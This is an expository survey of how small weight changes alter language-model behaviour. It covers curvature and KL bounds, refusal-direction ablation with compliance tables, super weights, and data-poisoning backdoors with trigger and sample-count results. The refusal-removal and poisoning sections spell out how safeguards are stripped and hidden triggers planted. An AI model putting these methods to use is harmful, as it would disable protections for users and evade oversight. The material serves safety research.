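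Such a spread needs nothing exotic. Imagine a model with a single weight that answers yes or no, where the log-odds of "yes" are the weight times some activation $a$. At even odds, the Fisher value is $a^2/4$, so an activation of 200 gives 10,000 and an activation of 0.2 gives 0.01. In the first case, a step of 0.01 shifts the log-odds by 2 and takes "yes" from 50 to 88 percent. In the second, it takes "yes" to 50.05 percent. (The exact divergence in the first case is 0.33 nats rather than 0.5, because the formula is accurate only for small changes and this one is no longer small.)

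Alignment and curvature fit into one expression. If an update of norm $\varepsilon$ to one layer is the rank-one matrix $\varepsilon\,u\,v^\top$, with $u$ and $v$ of length 1, then its effect on the prediction at a single token is

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,(v\cdot x)^2\,(u^\top G\,u),$$

where $G$ is the Fisher matrix for the layer's output instead of its weights. The middle factor measures how well the update matches the input, and the last measures how sensitive the rest of the model is to the direction in which the output moves. The norm is only one of three factors.

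Good evidence supports the activation version of the formula. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to the activations of 11 language models at several depths and compared the measured divergence with the predicted one. Over 99 cases, the median ratio was 1.000 and the range was 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also found that sensitivity varies greatly by direction. In the final stage of the model, which turns activations into token probabilities, the eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the 80th direction is about a fortieth as sensitive as the second. Tanvir and Zhong likewise found that activation changes of similar length can have quite different effects on predictions. These experiments changed activations, not weights, so they support only the last factor in the expression,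 while the first two rest on the algebra.

The bound from the three-gate theory is this curvature formula solved for the length of the step. It permits long steps in insensitive directions, but these steps can still be harmful on some prompts because $F$ is an average over prompts. A direction with an eigenvalue of 10,000 on one prompt in a million, and zero on all the others, has an average eigenvalue of 0.01. This average is the same as for the insensitive direction in the example above, but a step of 0.01 along this direction would change the prediction on that one prompt by about 0.5 nats.

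### Small differences over many steps

The calculations so far cover a single prediction. A model writing an answer chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input to the next prediction.

Suppose an update creates a 1 percent chance, at each step, that the model chooses differently from before. The chance of at least one different choice over 200 steps is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87 percent. If the chance per step is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one different choice is 18 percent over 200 steps and 99 percent over 5,000, a normal length for a reasoning model's solution.

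How much this matters depends on what the different choice is. At one extreme, each step is a choice between two equally good wordings, and the update shifts the odds from 50–50 to 51–49. The KL divergence between the old and new models is then 0.0002 nats per step. Divergences add up along a text, so the total over 200 steps is 0.04 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the change in the probability of any kind of answer to about 14 percentage points. If both models used the same random numbers, they would usually choose different wordings at some point, but a reader would have trouble telling which model wrote which text.

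At the other extreme, the update raises the probability of one damaging action, such as a command that deletes files, from one in a million to 1 percent at each step. This adds about 0.08 nats of KL divergence per step, or 16 nats over 200 steps. The chance that the action occurs at least once in those 200 steps rises from 0.02 percent to 87 percent.

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, but they are not. If the model corrects half of its deviations, the 87 percent figure falls to 63 percent. But one early deviation can also lead to a situation where later choices differ by much more than 1 percent. The token-replacement experiments in *Sparse but Critical* show a few choices deciding the outcome.

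Some software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. If there are two possible tokens and a weight update raises the probability of one from 49.9 to 50.1 percent, the software will now pick that token every time instead of the other, even though the KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.000008 nats.

### Large updates that change nothing

A large update can also have no effect at all. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, work this out for networks that use ReLU, a simple function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. For two layers with a ReLU between them,

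$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = \left(\tfrac{1}{c}W_2\right)\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,W_1 x).$$

Let $c$ be 10 and let each matrix have a norm of 64. The first matrix moves by 576 and the second by 57.6, so the weights as a whole move by 579, more than six times their original norm of 90.5. Every nonzero weight changes, and if the original matrices had full rank, so do the changes. Yet the network gives exactly the same output for every input, so the KL divergence is zero.

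Rescaling also alters the curvature. After the first matrix grows tenfold, a step of fixed length in it causes 100 times less divergence, so an eigenvalue of 10,000 for steps in that matrix becomes 100. A step of length 0.01 must now have length 0.1 to have the same effect, and the divergence is still ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. The divergence stays the same even though the step length and the curvature both depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dinh and colleagues used this to argue against the theory that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat region of the loss, since rescaling can make the loss around the same function arbitrarily sharp.

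Most current language models do not use plain ReLU layers, but their weights can also change without changing the function they compute. In attention, for example, multiplying the value matrix by $c$ and dividing the output matrix by $c$ leaves the result unchanged. The rotated layers in *The Path Not Taken* relied on the same kind of symmetry. Measures that are unaffected by rescaling solve only part of the problem, because rescaling is just one of the ways different weights can give the same function, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out.

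Ordinary gradient descent would not take this path by itself, because the loss is constant along it and so the gradient has no component in that direction. The example proves that parameters can move a large distance without any change in behavior, but it isn't evidence that real training runs look like this.

### A limit on small updates, and why it is weak

A network's output probabilities are a continuous function of its weights, so on a fixed input, a small enough update must have a small effect on them. The previous examples are consistent with this. The practical question is how small the update has to be.

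Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, answer it for plain ReLU networks. Let the network $f$ have $L$ layers and the input have length at most $B$. Write $\|\cdot\|_2$ for the length of a vector and the spectral norm of a matrix. If no layer changes by more than $1/L$ of its own spectral norm, then

$$\|f_{new}(x) - f_{old}(x)\|_2 \;\le\; e\,B \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|\Delta W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

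An update to one layer's weights changes that layer's output by at most the spectral norm of the update times the length of the layer's input. Each later layer can stretch that change by at most its own spectral norm, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The factor $e$, about 2.72, allows for changes in several layers that reinforce one another.

If each layer of a 32-layer network changes by 0.1 percent and the input has length 1, the output can move by at most 0.087 when every spectral norm is 1, which is a useful guarantee. When every spectral norm is 2, the product of the norms is $2^{32}$, and the limit rises to about 370 million. To guarantee a movement below 0.01 in the second case, no layer could change by more than about 3 parts in 100 trillion. Float32 resolves only about one part in 10 million, so hardly any update it can store would be small enough.

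The limit is so loose because it describes a worst case in which every layer receives the change along the direction that it stretches most. Standard transformer attention doesn't even have a finite limit of this kind over all possible inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the architecture and constrained the weights to give the model a Lipschitz bound, a number $K$ such that the output moves at most $K$ times as far as the input. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted 21 percent of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

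In practice, that model stayed far below its worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. The bound concerns changes to the input, but a similar problem arises with changes to the weights. A change in an early layer reaches the output through all the later ones, so the guarantee for those weights depends on how much the later layers can amplify a change in their input.

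Better guarantees exist for random changes. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) derives bounds for ReLU networks that do not grow with the product of spectral norms, because random noise rarely lines up with the directions that the layers stretch most. But training updates align with their inputs and lower the loss on deliberately chosen data, so a network can tolerate substantial random noise and still respond strongly to a trained update of the same size.

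### What fits into 208 bits

The number of bits in an update limits how much information it can add, whatever its effect on the output. The most extreme case is the 13-number update by Morris and colleagues. At 16 bits per number, it holds 208 bits, the same as 26 characters of plain text, such as "think step by step, please".

A 208-bit update is the size of 26 characters of text at 8 bits each, which is too small to teach reading and arithmetic from scratch. Choosing one of a million existing behaviors takes about 20 bits, so 208 bits are enough for ten such choices. If an update this small produces a skill, the rest of what the skill requires must come from the pretrained model or from the fixed code that applies the update.

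The construction of the update fits this picture. For each matrix, Morris and colleagues took the two strongest rank-one pieces of the pretrained weights and used the 13 numbers to recombine them:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{13} v_i P_i\right)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two strongest pieces, the $P_i$ are fixed random 2-by-2 matrices, and the $v_i$ are the trained numbers, shared across the whole network. The update can act only through directions that were already prominent after pretraining.

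The headline gain on GSM8K, from 76 to 91 percent, depends on the baseline score. In a second set of results, which uses another team's baseline scores, the same untrained model gets 88.2 percent, and training 13 numbers raises this to 91.8. Harder tests are more informative. Averaged over six math benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 percent with all 7.6 billion, so training just 13 achieved about two-thirds of the full gain.

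The base model also makes a large difference. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. We would expect both results if the update mainly selects from what the model learned in pretraining, since a model that has learned more needs less added to it. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which could explain its advantage.

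Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make part of the bit argument exact. Suppose an update takes $C$ bits to write down, training uses $m$ problems, and a checker marks $n$ sampled answers to each problem right or wrong. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{training accuracy} - \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

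where true accuracy means accuracy on new problems from the same source.

The proof uses a counting argument. For any one update, the chance that luck raises its accuracy on the training problems by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. There are at most $2^C$ updates of $C$ bits, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the main part of the formula. The remaining terms account for updates of different lengths and for the randomness of the sampled answers.

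For a 208-bit update, GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, 64 answers per problem and 95 percent confidence, the bound subtracts 11.6 percentage points from training accuracy. A model that got 91 percent of its training problems right would therefore be guaranteed about 79 percent on new ones. At around 17,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes, the subtracted term reaches 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing. An update to all 7.6 billion weights, at 16 bits each, is far larger than that.

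Zhu, Alur and Kang applied the theorem to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in four areas: math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA and RL, then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate it and rounded the adapter's numbers to five possible values. The final updates were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long. The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, and within 6 to 11 points of the updated models' measured accuracies.

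These updates are too small to be lists of memorized answers. The programming update has one bit for every 147 training tasks, so it must have changed how the model approaches programming problems in general. An update that is small in bits is therefore more likely to affect its task broadly than in patches. The theorem does not cover other tasks, but the researchers tested those separately. After the math update, the model's guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 25.9 points above the base model's score.

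The small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy, although their updates were on average 14,796 times as compressible. Almost all the bits in the teachers' updates were unnecessary for the score. The length of an update also doesn't measure the effort needed to find it, because the theorem counts only the final adapter, not the much larger update that the researchers used to find it.

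A change that takes only a few bits to specify can still make behavior drastically different. For example, suppose a chess program scores every legal move and plays the best one. Changing one bit can make it play the worst one instead. The program keeps all of its chess knowledge but now loses nearly every game. We cannot determine by counting bits whether RL can do anything comparable to a language model's motives.

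## Editing a single direction in the weights, with refusal as the main case

Researchers can test step 2 of the shallow reading directly by editing a model's weights by hand. The best-studied edit removes refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction in the residual stream that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models rarely refused anything when this direction was removed, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too.

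### Finding the refusal direction

The method, called difference-in-means, is simple. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies within a group, such as the topic and length of an instruction, and leaves what differs between the groups. Each layer gives its own candidates for $r$. The researchers ruled out any candidate whose removal changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by 0.1 nats of KL divergence or more, and kept the one that worked best for removing refusal.

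If $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, then $\hat r^\top x$ measures how far an activation $x$ points along it. Removing the direction means subtracting that component everywhere in the model:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B used a refusal phrase in 1 percent of its answers to harmful requests, down from 95 percent. A separate classifier judged 15 percent of the answers safe, down from 97 percent. When the researchers instead added the direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

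### The size of the edit

This intervention acts on activations, but an equivalent change to the weights exists because the residual stream is a sum of terms $W_k t_k$, each a matrix multiplied by its input. Removing the direction from the sum is the same as removing it from every term:

$$x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x = \sum_k \left(W_k - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W_k\right) t_k.$$

Each matrix that writes to the residual stream therefore changes by $\Delta W = -\hat r\,\hat r^\top W$. This is a column, $\hat r$, multiplied by a row, $\hat r^\top W$, so its rank is one.

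A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let $\hat r$ be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=-\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-0.6\\1.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&1.6\\-0.6&-1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For any input, the new matrix's output is a multiple of $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. All four weights changed, and the norm of the change is 71 percent of the norm of $W$.

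That percentage is large only because the example has two dimensions. In a residual stream of width $d$, a matrix's squared norm is divided among $d$ perpendicular directions, so a typical direction accounts for $1/d$ of the squared norm and $1/\sqrt d$ of the norm. In Llama-3 70B, where the width is 8,192, a typical direction accounts for about 1.1 percent of the norm. The refusal direction may account for somewhat more or less.

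The edit is low-rank but not sparse. Each weight changes by roughly 1.1 percent of the size of a typical weight, and if the weights follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them change enough to alter their bfloat16 values. Measured by update sparsity, the edit looks larger than most of the RL runs that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. It has a strong effect because all of the change to the residual stream falls along one direction that matters for refusal.

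### Behavior after the edit

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer. The figures from before the edit were measured with each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

| Model | Before | After, default system prompt | After, no system prompt |
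|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The edit raised Qwen 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 7.0 to 79.2 percent. The Llama-2 models changed about as much when they had no system prompt, but much less with their default one, which tells them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Qwen's default prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant. The wording can explain only part of this difference at most, because Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5 percent of requests when the researchers gave it Llama-2's prompt. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. The edit therefore did not remove every way the Llama-2 models could avoid a harmful answer.

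The models kept most of their other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent, and its GSM8K score from 91.2 to 90.8. The average loss across the 13 models was below 1 percent on every benchmark except one. Qwen 7B, the source of the most quoted compliance figure, lost the most on GSM8K, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 percent. The losses were small partly because the selection rule had already excluded directions with large effects on harmless prompts.

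The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, on which all 13 models did worse. When the researchers asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model disputed the premise. The edited model called the reports "intriguing" and listed possible motives for a cover-up. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark's topics, which include conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to those that models refuse. But contradicting a false premise is not a refusal, so the direction seems to affect more than refusal.

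The researchers also took the refusal direction from four chat models and measured it in the pretrained models they came from, which had received no safety training. The readings were again high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. Pretraining had apparently already produced the representation, and later training connected it to refusal, much as we would expect from step 2.

The other experiment was a single prompt asking the edited Llama-3 8B to sort five requests into ones it should accept and ones it should reject. It rejected the same three as the original model, including a request to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Its stated reason was that this was "a factual question, but it's not a request for a creative response". The edit had changed how the model behaved without changing which requests it said it should reject. One example can't establish how common this is, but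 it is a reason not to rely on a model's own account when checking what an edit changed.

### More than one refusal direction

Later work has revised the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its ordinary answers, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

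They found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative coefficients, and in a refusal cone each of those combinations controls refusal. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, though the effect weakened as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

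Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that removing one could weaken another in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore searched for directions that stayed at the same strength when they removed the others, and found several. Each was weaker than the difference-in-means direction, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction alone.

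The new method also had smaller side effects. It reduced the drop in TruthfulQA performance by 40 percent on average, so part of the damage in the earlier experiments came from an imprecise choice of direction. For many newer models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most difference-in-means directions had side effects too large for a usable edit.

The edit is still small. Removing five typical perpendicular directions from a weight matrix of width 8,192 would change it by about 2.5 percent of its norm, and the change would have rank five.

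In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse in the same way regardless of the reason. They computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, such as hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model has no means to do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

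Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, until the model refused nearly everything. They compare this shared effect to a single control knob. The style of refusal differed, with one direction leading to moral objections and another to reminders that the model is not human.

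Removing the directions had more varied effects. Each was removed on its own from three models, and in 27 of the 33 cases the model then answered fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. But when the direction removed was computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, the share was 87 percent in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama 3 and 81 percent in Gemma 2.

Removing a single direction can still eliminate most refusals if researchers compute it from varied enough examples. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that a direction computed from English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that refusal shares a mechanism across languages. The comparison most relevant to the shallow reading is within Gemma 2, where removing the direction for incomplete questions flipped none of the refusals and removing the mixed direction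 flipped 81 percent, even though each removal is a rank-one change to every matrix involved.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Difference-in-means compares harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know which. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

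They measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the formatting that follows it, just before the model answers. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point and those for other accepted requests at the second. The model had represented the request's harmfulness by the end of the instruction, and the decision to answer appeared separately, a few tokens later.

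To test causation, Zhao and colleagues added a question after a harmless instruction, asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse the instruction when the question is absent.

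Readers discussing *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* online pointed out a weakness in the test. "No" is the answer for a harmless instruction, but it is also a word of refusal, so pushing the model toward refusal words could keep the reply at "No" whatever its assessment of the instruction. The two directions clearly have different effects, but the unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the assessment stayed the same.

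Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result avoids this problem. They trained models to accept harmful instructions, and the harmfulness readings hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the harmfulness and refusal signals diverge in certain layers in five model families. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) could still detect harm in a model's activations in many cases where a translated request had got past its refusals.

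A model's behavior can therefore flip while it still represents the request as harmful. This supports step 2, because the pretrained computation that recognizes a harmful request survives and only its connection to the answer changes. It gives much less support to step 3, the claim that the model's aims stay the same, because a harmfulness reading shows what information the model has but not whether it tends to avoid harm. A person can likewise know that an act is harmful and do it anyway. The surviving signal is useful mainly to people monitoring the model. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that caught 75 percent of persuasion-based attacks on a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

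### Deleting a single weight

The refusal edit changes a specific behavior and leaves the model coherent. An even smaller edit can destroy a model's ability to write text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, did this by setting a single weight to zero. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing among at each step, rose about a thousandfold.

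Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models and found the same collapse in all of them. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, an extra 8.4 nats of loss per token. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B added only 0.014 nats per token on ordinary web text, even though that edit changes billions of weights and the deletion changes a handful at most.

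These weights affect the model so strongly because they create enormous activations that the rest of the model depends on. They are in matrices that write to the residual stream, and in OLMo-1B, nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Size alone does not identify them. When the researchers deleted the largest weights in five other models, they found no measurable effect.

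The damage can also be repaired without restoring the original weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about OLMo-1B, describes deleting a super weight and training a rank-one patch that recovered around 93 percent of the lost performance. The patch worked differently from the deleted weight.

Super weights are weak evidence about dangerous behavior, because a model that can't produce a sentence can't carry out a plan. The refusal edit is more worrying because it leaves the model as capable as before.

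### Adding and subtracting traits

Researchers can also edit a trait without first finding a direction in the activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from two small fine-tuning runs on the same model. One trains the model to show a behavior, such as sycophancy, and the other trains it to do the opposite. Subtracting one weight update from the other gives a direction in weight space:

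$$\Delta_{\text{trait}} = \Delta\theta_{+} - \Delta\theta_{-}, \qquad \theta_{new} = \theta \pm k\,\Delta_{\text{trait}}.$$

In both runs, the model also learns things unrelated to the trait, such as the format of the training examples. The subtraction should cancel much of that. The size of $k$ sets the strength of the edit, and its sign determines whether the edit adds or removes the trait.

The researchers used weight arithmetic to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. These changes often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than changes made by adding a direction to the activations, before the model's general abilities declined. When fine-tuning on a task had made models more sycophantic or too willing to comply, weight arithmetic partly reversed the drift while keeping the gains on the task.

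This evidence is closer to real training than the refusal edit is, because both updates used in the subtraction came from gradient descent. The behavior also covered more than one kind of answer. But the researchers chose the trait and wrote training data to produce it, so we can't infer from the result how often a developer would introduce the trait by accident.

### From direct edits to ordinary training

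A direct edit proves that a small change to the model's weights can have a large effect, but it can't show that ordinary training would produce that change.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal quickly. Arditi and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 16 to fine-tune Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model's rate of refusal phrases fell from 95 percent to zero, slightly below the rate after the direct edit. This experiment does not establish that fine-tuning suppresses the same direction, and every training example demonstrated the behavior the researchers wanted.

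Super weights have the most power to break a model, but training them doesn't necessarily improve it. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 61 percent to about 25, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61 percent to 64, and LoRA raised it to 67.

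Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce the loss on its training examples, so it may not move them toward an edit that a researcher could make by hand. Whether training removes a safeguard or adds a harmful behavior depends on the examples, the rewards, and how the model generalizes from them.

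## Hidden triggers learned from a few hundred examples

A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a code phrase, is in the input. Ordinary training on a few hundred examples can add one, and the model then behaves normally for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Backdoors are therefore a good test of the intuition that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior only slightly.

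### Poisoning during pretraining

An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data, which means adding doctored examples to it. To find out how many examples this takes, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the most of a computing budget. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, the researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained each version three times.

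The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, or about one token in 620,000 for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a 0.1 percent share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

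Gibberish is a crude behavior, so the researchers also tried a more specific one. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, a public model with saved checkpoints, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. The model needed more of them when many shared a batch, perhaps because learning the behavior takes a certain number of separate gradient steps.

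The researchers also tested phrases similar to the trigger. The model usually stayed in English, so it had learned to recognize the trigger quite precisely. It was less precise when whole batches were poisoned, but a little training on clean data soon fixed that. One such model scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight standard benchmarks tested.

Further training on clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Three versions of the attack that had all reached nearly 100 percent success faded at different rates, so a backdoor's strength just after poisoning is a poor guide to how long it will last.

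### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, most of them harmless in the larger sets. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the researchers fitted the success rate with

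$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61 percent in a dataset of 1,000 and 49 percent in one of 100,000. With 50, the rates are 86 and 85 percent. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one only summarizes their runs.

They examined one model in more detail, after training it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it. It refused 93 percent of those with a near-trigger. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 percent, but the same fine-tuning without poison lowered the score to 50 percent, so the backdoor was not the cause.

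The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The model needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor with over 80 percent success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In Llama, clean fine-tuning eventually reversed the effect. When all the poisoned examples came first, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean ones.

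### From few examples to a small update

These results are about the number of examples, and Souly and colleagues did not measure parameter distance. For the fine-tuning runs, it is possible to estimate a limit. With an optimizer like Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, according to *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method. One pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 32 steps. At the learning rate of 0.00005 that Souly and colleagues used, this gives

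$$|\Delta w| \lesssim 32 \times 0.00005 = 0.0016.$$

In a layer 4,096 units wide, where a typical weight is around 0.016, that is a tenth of the weight's size.

The true limit is somewhat higher, because Adam can take a larger step when a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and then suddenly isn't. With common settings, the formula in the original paper allows about 3.2 times the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky prove a strict worst case that is ten times the learning rate in their example, which would raise the limit to 0.016. Many recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Over 32 steps, even a fairly strong setting of 0.1 would shrink a weight by less than 0.02 percent.

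Real weights usually move much less than this limit, because successive steps partly cancel. But even a change of 0.0016 per weight allows a drastic change in behavior. In the earlier example of a matched update, changing each weight by 0.00024, less than a sixth of this limit, changed a layer's output by as much as the output's own size.

The experiments also illustrate the earlier point that the number of examples does not limit how far the weights can move. With the same 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, the run takes 3,125 steps and the limit rises to 0.16, yet the attack succeeds about equally often. For GPT-3.5, with the dataset kept at 1,000 examples, a learning rate 16 times higher reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number of steps was the same, so the weights could move up to 16 times as far in the run that needed fewer examples.

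The inference fails altogether for the models trained from scratch. Their weights started out random, so the weight update reflects everything the models learned, including what they learned from the 250 documents.

### Direct measurements of a backdoor's weight change

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured weight changes in small models that answered questions about capital cities. A trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the models agree with the user's wrong suggestion. About 250 of the roughly 2,050 training examples contained the trigger, and the models saw each example six times. The backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 88 percent.

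Fine-tuning on clean data changed the matrices by 0.06 to 0.11 percent of their norm. Those runs took about 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, so each weight could have moved by up to 0.02 under the step-count bound. If a typical weight is around 0.03, the measured change is roughly 0.00003 per weight, hundreds of times smaller than that bound.

The size of the update rose and fell with the learning rate in both clean and backdoored models, so size alone could not identify a backdoor. However, in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families, the token on which the update's effect differed most from that of clean fine-tunes was part of the trigger. The weights Khilar examined therefore contained a trace of the backdoor, but the attack did not depend on them. Resetting them all to their original values left it working 97 percent of the time.

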